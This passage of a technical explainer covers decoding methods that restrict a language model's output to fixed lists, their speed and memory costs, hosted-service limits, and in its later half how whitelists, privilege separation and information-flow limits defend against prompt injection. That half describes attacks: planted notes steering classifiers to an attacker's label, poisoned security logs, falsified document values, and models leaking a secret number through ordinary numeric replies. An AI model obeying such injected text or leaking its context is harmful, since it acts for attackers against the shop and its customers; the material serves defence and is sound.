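| RICHES, larger model | 46.7 | 51.1 | 28.2 |

Jain and colleagues report gains of 15 and 11 points over repeated searches on the two harder sets, but those figures compare the larger model with a baseline that uses the smaller one. When both use the same model, the gains are 6.8 and 1.6 points.

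Jain and colleagues also had another model judge whether the copied statements supported each answer. On HotpotQA, RICHES scored only 36.5 out of 100, although every copied statement came from the corpus. In a sample of 50 failures, the needed statement was in the index but the search missed it in 52% of cases. In another 40%, the statement was missing from the index or didn't make sense on its own. They didn't measure how well the outputs read.

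### Required words in free text

Grid beam search, which Hokamp and Liu introduced for translation, only requires the output to contain certain words. The model can surround the approved terms with false or clumsy text, and nobody can check every possible output in advance, as they could with a whitelist.

The method keeps a separate beam for each number of required tokens used so far, so five one-token words need six beams. At each step, the search can add a free token to a partial text, which keeps it in the same beam, or a required token, which moves it to the next one. Only texts in the last beam, which contain all the required words, can become the output.

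In Hokamp and Liu's tests, a simulated user corrected English-to-German translations by supplying up to three missing words at a time. After three corrections, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 18.4 to 43.9. Part of that gain was automatic, because the supplied words came from the human translation used for scoring. In a test with technical terms that software extracted from earlier translations, scores rose by about 2 points for German and French and almost 14 for Portuguese.

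Texts at the same level compete for places in the beam, which biases the search toward using common words first. Papay and Klinger corrected this bias in September 2026. Suppose a reply must contain "refund" and "porcelain". The beginning "Your refund" might have a probability of 0.05 and "The porcelain" 0.002, so the search favors "Your refund".

The correction also multiplies each beginning's score by the overall probability of the word it still lacks. If that probability is 0.0001 for "porcelain" and 0.01 for "refund", "Your refund" scores 0.000005 and "The porcelain" scores 0.00002, so the beginning with the rare word now leads.

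They tested this by having TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, write 1,000 one-sentence stories, each containing five random words. For comparison, they ran the older method from Anderson and colleagues, which keeps a separate beam for every combination of words used, up to 32 for five words. A negative correlation in the table means that common words came earlier.

| Method | Correlation between word frequency and position | Average negative log-probability (lower is better) | Seconds per text |
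|---|---|---|---|
| Beam for every combination | 0.02 (not significant) | 58.40 | 46.6 |
| Grid beam search | −0.10 | 60.81 | 21.2 |
| Corrected grid beam search | 0.03 (not significant) | 60.48 | 22.0 |

The correction removed the ordering bias and took almost no extra time, but it closed only about a seventh of the gap in probability between grid beam search and the slower method.

The effect was larger in a more natural test that accepted any form of a word, such as "ran" for "run". The test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 400 sets of related words. The correlation went from −0.28 to −0.06, and the typical text became nearly three times as probable.

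Papay and Klinger measured quality by probability and didn't ask people to rate the sentences. They also left the required words out of the prompt, whereas a developer would normally include them. In early trials that included them, the correction performed erratically, because mentioning a word in the prompt changes how likely the model is to use it.

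## How much time and memory does the restriction cost?

For the shop's four complaint reasons, the extra computing is too small to notice. It can matter for a list of 10,000 product names, a server that handles a hundred customers at once, or a wide beam. The cost has four parts:

| Part | When the software pays it | What it grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the list | Once for each list | Length of the list, size of the vocabulary |
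| Computing the mask | Every step, for every partial answer | Size of the vocabulary, or only the number of allowed tokens if the software worked them out in advance |
| Applying the mask | Every step, for every partial answer | Size of the vocabulary |
| Running extra beams | Every step | Beam width, answer length, number of simultaneous requests |

Xu and Bouyarmane timed the second and third parts with Qwen3-8B, whose vocabulary has about 151,000 tokens, and a list of 1,000 software tool names. XGrammar, an engine for general grammars, took about 6 microseconds (millionths of a second) to compute a mask. Applying the mask took about 31 microseconds, whichever engine had computed it. The model takes roughly 10,000 microseconds per step, so for a single request the mask adds less than half a percent to the time of each step.

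### Why long lists slow a general engine

A general engine accepts any pattern, so it treats a list as the pattern "late delivery, or damaged item, or wrong item, or refund" and converts that into a finite automaton. The textbook method stores the automaton as a table with one row per state and one column for each of the 256 byte values (a byte is roughly a character). A list of 2,000 tool names of 30 characters each needs up to 15.4 million entries, nearly all of which mark bytes that can't lead to an allowed answer.

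At each step, the engine runs every token in the vocabulary through the table to find which ones are allowed. With 32,000 tokens of four characters each, this takes 128,000 lookups. The table is about 47 megabytes, too large for the processor's fast cache, so the lookups also get slower as the whitelist grows.

Xu and Bouyarmane estimate that preparing 2,000 names this way takes 25 to 50 seconds. Real engines avoid most of that work. XGrammar sorts the vocabulary in advance so it has less to check at each step. LLGuidance, the engine behind the Guidance library, prepares almost nothing and builds the automaton piece by piece during generation, but it must go through the vocabulary at every step.

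### How the trie automaton prepares its masks

Xu and Bouyarmane's own method, the trie automaton, computes every mask before generation starts. Trying every token at every node of the character tree would be a slow way to do this. Their tree for 10,000 tool names has 42,460 nodes, so with 151,000 tokens it would take 6.4 billion checks.

They use the Aho–Corasick algorithm, a method from 1975 for finding many search terms in a text in one pass. Here the search terms are the vocabulary's tokens, and the text is the tree:

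1. The software builds an automaton from the whole vocabulary. As it reads characters one at a time, this automaton reports every token that ends at the current character.
2. The software walks through the tree once, feeding each character to the automaton.
3. When the automaton reports a token of n characters, that token must have started n characters earlier. The software adds it to the list of allowed tokens at that earlier node.
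4. At a fork, the software notes the automaton's state, follows one branch, then restores the state and follows the next.

Suppose the whitelist contains the entry "refund" and the vocabulary contains "re", "ref", "refund", "fund" and "und". The automaton finds "re" after the second letter and "ref" after the third, both starting at the root. After the last letter it finds "refund", which starts at the root, "fund", which starts after "re", and "und", which starts after "ref". A single pass through the six letters therefore finds the allowed tokens at three different nodes.

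The number of operations grows with the sum, rather than the product, of the number of characters in the list and the vocabulary size. For 2,000 names, the vocabulary accounts for about 600,000 operations and the list for 240,000, so a longer list adds little. The table shows Xu and Bouyarmane's measurements.

| | 10 answers | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation, trie automaton (milliseconds) | 30 | 31 | 33 | 40 |
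| Preparation, XGrammar | 3 | 15 | 75 | 239 |
| Preparation, LLGuidance | 1 | 1 | 3 | 24 |
| One mask, trie automaton (microseconds) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| One mask, XGrammar | 9.5 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| One mask, LLGuidance | 121 | 73 | 85 | 141 |

The trie automaton becomes faster to prepare than XGrammar at about 300 answers, though this threshold depends on the model's vocabulary. With 1,000 answers, it was 6.4 times as fast for a 32,000-token vocabulary but only 1.2 times as fast for a 262,000-token one. The plain token tree that De Cao and colleagues used needs no matching against the vocabulary, so it suits short lists better. It took 4.5 milliseconds for 100 names and 369 milliseconds for 10,000.

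Xu and Bouyarmane tried storing XGrammar's masks in advance for 1,000 names. Lookups then matched the speed of their own method, but preparation took 6.5 seconds instead of 33 milliseconds, because XGrammar had to set up a separate checker for each of 6,786 states.

The stored masks take little memory, since most nodes allow only a few tokens. For 100,000 names, the tree averages 2.3 allowed tokens per node and takes about 8 megabytes. The vocabulary automaton takes about 150 megabytes for the model with a 262,000-token vocabulary, but all lists for that model can share it.

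### Many requests at once

A server usually handles requests in batches. The GPU (the graphics chip that runs the model) computes the next token for the whole batch in one step, while the CPU computes a separate mask for each request. With 128 requests, the masks took 0.01 milliseconds per step for the trie automaton, 0.78 for XGrammar and 3.7 for LLGuidance, compared with about 10 for the model. XGrammar's total is about 145 times what a single mask took in the same test, and LLGuidance's is about 120 times, so the masks were apparently computed one after another. Spreading the work over several CPU cores would shrink the gap between the methods.

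Xu and Bouyarmane also measured complete requests per second with vLLM, a widely used program for running models on servers, and 1,000 tool names.

| Requests in a batch | Trie automaton | XGrammar | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 23.9 | 6.2 | 13.6 |
| 32 | 70.4 | 7.4 | 40.4 |
| 256 | 219.4 | 7.5 | 103.8 |

At the largest batch size, the constrained run finished more than twice as many requests per second as the unconstrained run because its answers were shorter. The mask forces the model to stop at the end of a tool name, so constrained answers averaged 3.2 tokens, compared with 8.7 for unconstrained ones. The unconstrained run generated more tokens per second, about 900 compared with 700. A prompt or token limit that kept the unconstrained answers short would probably remove the constrained run's lead.

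In the last row, the trie automaton is 29 times as fast as XGrammar. Xu and Bouyarmane attribute this to a mask that is about 7 times as fast and a simpler route through the server. By their timings, the mask can explain only a small part of the speedup. At 256 requests, XGrammar's masks should take about 1.6 milliseconds of each step, so removing them would speed up the server by about 16%. The remaining factor of about 25 comes from the serving path.

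In vLLM, the trie automaton runs as a small function that looks up a stored mask, while XGrammar does more work, preparing the grammar for each request and tracking its state. XGrammar handles about 7.5 requests per second at any batch size, or one every 0.13 seconds, which suggests that requests wait in line for some part of this process. Preparing the list takes 0.075 seconds, more than half of that time, so a server that prepared it once and reused it might recover much of the lost speed. Xu and Bouyarmane warn that the factor of 29 applies only to vLLM, and they tested an early release of XGrammar, version 0.1.11.

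The reported timings for single requests are inconsistent. In one table, general engines take 0.05 seconds to answer from a list of 10, and the trie automaton takes 0.72. In another, vLLM's "guided choice" mode takes 0.10 seconds for 10,000 answers, compared with 5.88 seconds when the same list is written as a regular expression. Both of these timings use XGrammar, so the way a developer passes the list to the engine can matter more than the choice of engine. It is sensible to try the built-in choice mode before installing anything new.

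### Lists that change with every request

LLGuidance is the better choice when the software uses each list only once or a few times. For a list of 1,000 answers, it takes 30 milliseconds less to prepare than the trie automaton but about 0.084 milliseconds longer per mask. The trie automaton would therefore be faster overall only after about 350 masks, or 110 short answers.

Xu and Bouyarmane recommend LLGuidance for one-off lists of fewer than 500 answers and the trie automaton for large batches. The shop's list of 30 teapots, which a search engine picks anew for each message, clearly suits LLGuidance. But if the server already holds the trie automaton's vocabulary part in memory, preparing a new list typically takes under 5 milliseconds, and the difference hardly matters.

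### What a wider beam adds

With a beam of width 8, the model extends eight partial answers at each step, and the software needs a mask for each. All eight share the prompt, so the model processes it only once.

The unconstrained column above roughly indicates how much time beam search takes, since each partial answer uses about as much GPU time as a separate request. Eight requests together took about 12% longer than one request alone, and 256 took nearly five times as long. A small beam therefore adds little time when the GPU is idle. On a busy server, it takes up slots that other customers' requests would have used, so the GPU capacity used by a beam of eight approaches eight times that of greedy decoding.

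The mask's share of the time also grows. At 85 microseconds per mask, LLGuidance would add about 0.7 milliseconds per step for one request with a beam of 8, and the trie automaton would add about 0.005 milliseconds. Each partial answer also needs its own working memory for the tokens it has added. Xu and Bouyarmane mention a method by Chan and colleagues (2025) that lets partial answers with the same beginning share this memory.

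After "approve with", the only allowed continuation is "conditions" and the end token, so greedy decoding can insert both without running the model. SGLang calls this jump-forward decoding. Beam search still has to run the model, because it needs the probabilities of those tokens to rank the answers, but it can score both in one step.

### Searching a sorted list on the GPU

So far the CPU has computed the masks, so data has to travel between two chips at every step. Ye and colleagues avoid this with Parallel Prefix-Verification (PPV), which keeps the list on the GPU as a sorted table of token numbers. It works like looking up a word in a dictionary:

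1. Take the 50 tokens that the model considers most probable.
2. Add each one to the partial answer.
3. Find where the result would stand in the sorted list, by repeatedly halving the part of the list still to be searched.
4. Allow the token if the entry at that place begins with the result.

On the refund list, a search for "approve with" lands on "approve with conditions", which begins with it, so "with" is allowed. A search for "approve immediately" lands on the same entry, which doesn't begin with it, so the mask blocks "immediately". Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so about 23 comparisons are enough for six million titles. The GPU can also check all 50 tokens for all requests at the same time.

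Ye and colleagues report that PPV is up to 8.5 times as fast as a tree. The table shows the total time in seconds for two of their tasks, with one masked sample per query.

| Task | Queries | No constraint | Tree | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding DBpedia entries | 400 | 20.2 | 171.7 | 20.4 |
| Checking climate claims | 1,535 | 73.4 | 234.8 | 74.0 |

PPV added about 1% to the time. The tree added 152 seconds to the first task and 161 to the second, although the second had nearly four times as many queries. Most of that time was therefore probably spent loading the tree from a file, which Ye and colleagues describe as very slow. The difference would be much smaller on a server that loads the tree only once. Their correction for distortion also adds time. With up to four samples per answer, the first task took 76.9 seconds.

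### Flattening the tree

*Vectorizing the Trie* describes STATIC, a system that Google uses on YouTube to restrict a recommendation model to suitable videos. It moves the tree itself onto the chip. Trees normally suit these chips badly because nodes have different numbers of children scattered around memory, whereas GPUs and Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, work fastest when every request reads a block of the same size. STATIC numbers the nodes and writes all their branches into one long list. For the refund outcomes, it looks like this:

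| Node | Text so far | First position | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing) | 0 | approve → 1, refer → 2, reject → 3 |
| 1 | approve | 3 | end token, with → 4 |
| 2 | refer | 5 | to → 5 |
| 3 | reject | 6 | end token |
| 4 | approve with | 7 | conditions → 6 |
| 5 | refer to | 8 | manager → 7 |
| 6 | approve with conditions | 9 | end token |
| 7 | refer to manager | 10 | end token |

To find what may follow "reject", the chip looks up where the branches of node 3 start (position 6) and where those of node 4 start (position 7), which shows that node 3 has one branch. The chip still reads two positions, because the largest node at that depth has two branches, and then discards the second. It runs the same instructions for every partial answer, so it can process them all at once. For the first two tokens, where nodes have the most branches, STATIC instead uses a complete table of all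 possible pairs.

The tests ran a 3-billion-parameter model on a TPU, with 2 requests at a time and a beam width of 70. Each video had an identifier of 8 tokens from a special vocabulary of 2,048. The table shows how many milliseconds each method added to a step.

| Method | 100,000 videos | 20 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| STATIC | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.039 |
| PPV, 50 most probable tokens | 0.59 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
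| PPV, all 2,048 tokens | 6.4 | 34.1 | 38.7 |
| Tree on the CPU | 27.1 | 31.3 | ran out of memory |

With 20 million videos, STATIC added 0.25% to the model's running time, while the ordinary tree more than tripled it. PPV is also fairly quick when it checks only the top 50 tokens, but it can then miss allowed videos, because their tokens often rank lower than that with such a wide beam.

The CPU tree's 31 milliseconds per step works out to over 200 microseconds for each of the 140 partial answers, compared with Xu and Bouyarmane's 0.65 microseconds per mask. Most of that time goes to stopping the TPU, sending data to the CPU and waiting for a slow Python program to reply. A fast tree on the CPU can be good enough for an ordinary server, but a recommendation system with a 10-millisecond target per step has more reason to move the tree onto the chip.

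STATIC needs at most about 90 megabytes of the chip's memory per million videos, or 1.5 gigabytes for 20 million. A bare sorted list of 8-token identifiers, as in PPV, would take about 32 megabytes per million at four bytes per token.

The small vocabulary matters too, because the table of all token pairs takes 17 megabytes with 2,048 tokens but would take about 94 gigabytes with the 151,000 tokens of an ordinary language model. The system could then use such a table only for the first token, so its timings might not apply to lists of ordinary words. The software builds the flattened tree offline, so STATIC can't yet add or remove single items as stock changes.

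### Limits at hosted services

A developer who uses a company's model through its interface can't choose the engine and has to stay within the company's limits. OpenAI allows at most 1,000 enum values per schema, 15,000 characters in a single enum with more than 250 values, and 120,000 characters across all the names and values in a schema. OpenAI warns that the first request with a new schema takes longer, although according to one passage in its guide, this applies only to fine-tuned models.

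These limits have changed over time. The OpenAI forum thread *500 Enums Limitation in Structured Output* discusses an earlier limit of 500 values. In another thread, *Structured outputs - worked yesterday, broken today*, a developer found that a batch of requests failed because one enum had 7,590 characters and the limit was 7,500.

Xu and Bouyarmane give a limit of about 120 values for Google's Gemini, but Google Cloud's *Structured output* gives no number. It warns that enums with many values can contribute to an error, and advises developers to shorten the names or remove values. The schema also counts toward the limit on input length. The 120 figure matches a user's report about Gemini 1.5 Pro in the forum thread *Max number of enums in response Schema for structured output*. In *Error with too many enums in structured output*, another user reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed with about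 100 values and worked with 3. Both models are several generations old, so these reports are weak evidence about Gemini 4.

Xu and Bouyarmane estimated Anthropic's limit of about 200 values from a 180-second limit on preparing a schema. In their own tests, XGrammar prepared 100,000 names in 2.7 seconds, so a time limit that long doesn't imply such a short list. Anthropic also added support for more complex schemas in February 2026. For both Google and Anthropic, the only reliable way to check a list is to send it to the current model and see whether the service accepts it.

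Splitting a long list into groups also gets around these limits. The American diagnosis codes average about 7 characters, so a group of 273 has roughly 2,000 characters and fits easily within OpenAI's limits, as does the list of 273 group names that the model chooses from first. Every answer then requires a second request, and the first use of each group's schema may add a delay. Alternatively, developers can run an open model on their own server, where an engine such as the trie automaton can handle all the codes at once.

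## How much does a whitelist protect against attackers?

Customers write the text that the shop's model reads, and some may try to take control of the model. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text the model has to process, such as a complaint about a teapot, a product description, a review or an email. The model receives the developer's prompt and the customer's message as a single sequence of tokens, so it sometimes follows the customer's instructions instead of the shop's.

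Attackers may want the model to write commands that another program will carry out, reveal private data from its input, such as another customer's address, or produce offensive text that they can publish under the shop's name. The complaints whitelist stops the model from doing any of this directly, because none of its four entries contains a command, an address or an insult. The validity proof holds for any message, including a hostile one.

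The attacker can still push the model toward the wrong entry. For the complaints form this is a nuisance, but on the refund list the attacker may need only "approve", which pays out money.

### Steering the model to another allowed answer

Yao, Zhou and colleagues measured how easily planted text changes a label in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026). They asked five commercial systems to sort news articles into four topics and added a short note naming a wrong topic. Three of the systems are general language models, and the other two, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Jev 1.14, only choose from a list. A whitelist can't catch these attacks, because the attacker's topic is on it.

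The table shows the percentage of articles that the system put under the attacker's topic, excluding those it put there even without the note. The "stronger note" also claimed that the label was certain.

| System | Plain note | Stronger note | Stronger note, warning in prompt | Stronger note, full rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 63 | 100 | 99 | 33 |
| Kimi-K3 | 31 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 28 | 100 | 99 | 2 |
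| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Jev 1.14 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 3 |

The warning told the model not to follow instructions in the article, and the full rules also marked where the article began and ended. When Yao and colleagues moved the full rules from after the question to the system message, the part of a request meant for the developer's instructions, the stronger note's success rate against gpt-6-luna fell from 33% to 3%. The success rate of text written to get around the markers fell from 89% to 4%. The rules changed accuracy on ordinary articles by at most one point, so the shop has little reason to leave them out.

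These figures probably understate what a determined attacker can do, because the notes were written by hand. An automated search found texts that steered the two decision models in 95% and 78% of cases when the models ran without the rules.

A low-confidence alarm doesn't help much. Yao and colleagues set one to flag about 5% of ordinary articles. In their larger test, it missed 36–54% of successful attacks using the plain note on the three general models, and 95–100% of those using the stronger note. P(W) would probably do no better, since a steered model puts its probability on an allowed answer.

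Restricting the output helps most when the model would otherwise write free text. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, hid instructions in invented security logs. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, label each event, summarise it or recommend a response. The table shows the average percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
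|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 38 | 21 |
| Prompt marks log fields as untrusted | 8 | 31 | 13 |
| Marked fields and fixed outputs | 12 | 16 | 8 |

Replacing free summaries with fixed templates halved the attacks' success. Restricting the labels, which were already short, brought no gain. Against one type of attack, fixed outputs did worse, with 33% of malicious events labelled harmless compared with 15% without them. The margin of error is 7 to 9 points and the results come from a single older model, but the pattern makes sense because the hidden instruction has already influenced how the model reads the evidence before the restriction acts on the output.

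False values are also hard to block in documents. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested 3,000 injections in industrial paperwork and reports that falsified values were the most successful type in every task, working 74% to 97% of the time. Attempts to break the output format worked 61% to 71% of the time. A mask would stop the broken formats, but a false weight or date fits the schema as well as a true one.

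### Passing on only numbers and choices

An attack can do more harm when the output goes to an agent, a program in which a model picks actions such as sending an email or running a command. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting such a program between a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and a privileged model, which has the tools but never sees that text. If the quarantined model writes a summary, the software stores it in a variable that the privileged model can insert into a message for the user but can't read.

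This split works for tasks such as summarising an email, where the next action doesn't depend on the text's content. It fails when the acting model needs information from the text. An agent that fixes software bugs, for example, can't do much without details from the bug report.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the quarantined model report back, but only in four data types:

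| Type | What may pass | Why they consider it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | A whole number | An instruction needs words |
| Decimal | Any other number | It is still only a number |
| Boolean | True or false | It is equivalent to 0 or 1 |
| Enum | One string from a fixed list | The designer has checked every string in advance |

The quarantined model can combine these into records and short lists. The model provider's structured-output feature, usually a mask, enforces the format. The privileged model can send the quarantined model anything, because the quarantined model has no tools that an attacker could misuse.

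If the quarantined model reasons before it answers, its reasoning must not be passed on with the answer. A JSON reply with a reasoning field and an enum passes validation, but the reasoning is free text written by a model that has just read the attacker's message.

The shopping agent searches a test website with about 1.2 million items for the product a user asks for, reads the product pages and buys one. Anyone can write a review, so the quarantined model reads each one separately and returns two integers from 0 to 10, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant the review is. The privileged model sees only the median of each score and the number of reviews.

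The median limits what a single attacker can do. Suppose six honest reviews score 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and an attacker forces a seventh score of 0. The average drops from 8.2 to 7, but the median stays at 8. The median offers little protection when there are only one or two reviews, so a low review count is a reason for the agent to be careful.

A calendar agent arranges a meeting by email and can see the user's private calendar. An undefended version reads the other person's emails and the calendar together, so an attacker can ask for the calendar's contents by email. In the defended version, the quarantined model turns the emails into a list of suggested times, each chosen from a fixed set of one-hour slots. The privileged model compares those slots with the calendar and either proposes new times or books the meeting. A separate model, which never sees the incoming emails, writes the replies.

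An opaque variable holds the meeting's description, and the software copies it into the calendar. The attacker's words can therefore end up in a calendar entry, and any model that reads the entry later has to treat it as untrusted.

**The bug-fixing agent.** This agent can run commands on a computer, and anyone can write the bug reports. The defended version works in five steps:

1. The quarantined model reads the report, explores a copy of the code and fills in a record. It chooses the type of bug from a list of 52 and rates the fix as small, multi-site or complex.
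2. It adds the places in the code that matter. Each has a file number, a role such as "region suspected to contain the bug", and its first and last line.
3. A planning model, which sees the record but not the report, writes three possible plans.
4. A judge that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
5. The privileged model gets the record and that plan, and fixes the bug in a clean copy of the code.

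The quarantined model returns a file number instead of a file path, because a path is a string and an attacker steering the model could put any text in it. Before the run, the software sorts all the files and numbers them from zero. If the model returns 212, ordinary software looks up the matching path. The attacker can still make the model pick the wrong file but can't make it invent a name. A whitelist of plain phrases works the same way when a lookup table supplies the database code for each phrase.

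Jacob and colleagues tested each agent with and without the separation. Usefulness is the share of tasks completed when nobody attacks, and attack success is the share of attacks that achieved their goal.

| Agent | Model | Version | Usefulness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | Undefended | 21.8% | 31.7% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | Defended | 22.4% | 0.0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | Undefended | 90.0% | 63.0% |
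| Calendar | GPT-4o | Defended | 91.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | Defended | 45.0% | 0.0% |

The shopping and calendar agents did no worse with the defense, gaining three of 500 shopping requests and one of 100 meetings. The shopping test is weak, though, because even the undefended agent failed almost four in five requests. The bug-fixing agent solved about 42 fewer of its 180 bugs. Bug reports explain the expected and actual behavior in words, and the record has no room for that explanation.

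Each test used one fixed attack, so the zeros alone are modest evidence. The design is stronger evidence because the acting model never receives the attacker's sentences, though this assumes that the model treats a number only as a number.

### False content without instructions

Jacob and colleagues' threat model excludes false content that misleads a model without giving it a new task. For example, a bug report can blame a file that works, and the record will then contain a valid file number and valid line numbers for the wrong file. They accept that this can make the agent less useful, but they don't count it as prompt injection. The distinction matters little to the shop, because a customer who falsely reports a broken teapot gets the same database entry as one who steers the model to "damaged item".

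*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that browse the web. Its software hides reviews, comments and other outside text behind placeholders, and the agent asks a quarantined model typed questions about them. Of a set of strengthened attacks against an agent using GitLab, a site for managing code, 17% succeeded with no defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt, and none when the text was hidden. On the paper's own test sites, the defence made tasks 1.05 to 1.84 times as expensive.

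An attacker who controls every typed answer can still mislead the agent. Suppose a user wants to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't read the project names, so it asks of each one, "Is this project name dotfiles?" If the attacker's project gets a false "yes", the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the candidates and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering. When the agent scores reviews, asking about each one separately, with no memory of the others, also stops a hostile review from changing the other scores.

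Processing each document in a separate model call limits the damage any one document can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that looks for invoices among a user's files. A separate call checks each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a hostile file is counted as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by sending a real one.

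OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* similarly recommends enums, fixed schemas and required field names between the steps of an agent, so that attackers have no free-text channel for instructions or data. It also tells developers to keep untrusted text out of developer messages and to have a person approve tool use. According to the guide, structured outputs and isolation "greatly reduce, but don't fully remove" the risk. A fixed schema removes the free-text channel only if none of its fields accepts free text.

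OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company limits how much the worker can pay out. The shop can apply this to its refund list by having ordinary software check that the order exists, cap the amount and send large refunds to a person for review, whatever the model chose.

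### How much can one answer carry?

A restricted answer still carries some information. If a field allows K different answers, one answer carries at most log₂ K bits, where each bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The limit for several fields is the sum of their individual limits.

| Output | Possible answers | Most it can carry, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Complaint reason | 4 | 2 |
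| Age from 0 to 120 | 121 | 6.9 |
| American diagnosis code | 74,719 | 16.2 |
| Price from 0.00 to 999.99 | 100,000 | 16.6 |
| 32-bit integer | 4.3 billion | 32 |
| Ten fields with 1,000 options each | 10³⁰ | 99.7 |

Computers usually store a plain English character in 8 bits, so a 32-bit integer can encode four characters and the ten fields together about twelve. A nine-digit identity number takes about 30 bits. Three of the fields with 1,000 options could hold one, while the complaints field would need at least 15 replies. An attacker can receive the number only if it is in the model's input and the attacker can see and control each answer.

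*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft agent that uses this limit on how much information an answer can carry. FIDES labels every piece of data with its source and type, and ranks the types by how much information they can carry, from Booleans through enums to free strings. When the agent needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model answers under a mask. A developer can then let a yes-or-no answer influence an important action, because it carries at most 1 bit, but prevent a string from doing so.

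Bits measure how much information an answer can carry, but even a one-bit answer can do harm, such as when it decides whether to pay a refund. The ranking by bits is a good guide to how hard it is to smuggle out data or an instruction, but the shop still has to decide which yes-or-no answers a stranger may influence.

List length matters for the same reason. A list of 100 32-bit integers can encode 400 characters, enough for a paragraph of instructions or a customer's address. Jacob and colleagues cap list lengths at a small number to prevent attacks that rebuild text from permitted values. The calendar agent has about 63 slots in a week, so each entry carries roughly 6 bits. Ten entries would carry about 60 bits, and a list with no limit could carry any amount.

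Numbers need limits too, since an integer with no maximum can be as long as the attacker likes. Nikolić and colleagues require a minimum and a maximum for every number, allow at most ten options in an enum and let the agent query each hidden element five times. Five enum answers then carry at most 16.6 bits in total. A range alone limits decimals very little, because the standard 64-bit format has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ values between 0 and 1, or 62 bits. Fixing the number of decimal places, as in the shop's price format, removes most of that capacity.

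### Numbers that models choose

A model can also give away part of its input without being told to. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a random secret number and told them to keep it private. All eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers then made ordinary requests, mostly for numbers, and trained a separate program to guess the secret from the replies.

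A two-digit secret contains 6.64 bits. The table shows how many of those bits seven of the models revealed in their replies, in the attacker's best case.

| Model | Bits revealed, out of 6.64 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.55 |
| Grok 4 | 1.43 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.02 |

The program recovered every two-digit secret from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. With four digits, it recovered the whole secret 82% of the time for Opus and 44% for Gemini, while a random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. With eight digits, it got 41% of the individual digits right for Gemini, compared with 10% by chance. It recovered nothing measurable from Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano at four digits or more.

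Stricter secrecy instructions made the leak worse for some models. For Opus, the program did no better than chance after a one-line instruction, but got 64% of digits right after a long, strict policy. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, and Gemini leaked under every wording. Fairoze and colleagues suspect that avoiding the secret leaves a trace in the model's other numbers.

The experiment favored the attacker because the replies often contained dozens of freely chosen numbers, the attacker knew the length of the secret, and the researchers could train their program on the same model beforehand. Requests for open-ended writing revealed almost nothing. A single field with four options can reveal at most 2 bits per reply. Still, the result undermines the idea that a number is harmless because it contains no words, and it applies most to fields with a wide range that a customer can query repeatedly.

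The simplest protection is to keep secrets out of the input, because the model can't leak data it isn't given. It can sort complaints without the customer's card number or anyone else's order history.

### Who writes the list

All of this assumes that the shop controls the whitelist. It needs to, because output constraints set by an untrusted party can weaken a model's refusals. A service that lets customers submit their own schemas should treat those schemas as untrusted input.

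The whitelist's entries need the same care. Jacob and colleagues count an enum as safe only because the designer has checked every string, and several kinds of whitelist are built without that check. If the answer must be a span copied from the customer's letter, the mask guarantees that the output is the customer's own words, and the customer may be the attacker. A shortlist of product names from a search engine has the same weakness if outside sellers write the names, because a name can contain an instruction.

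These lists are still useful when the output goes to a person or a database field that no model reads. If the output goes to a model that can act, the shop can number the entries, as the bug-fixing agent numbers its files. The quarantined model sees the 30 seller-written names and returns a number from 0 to 30, with 0 for "none of these". Ordinary software then uses the number to find the product, and the acting model gets its price and stock level without reading the name.
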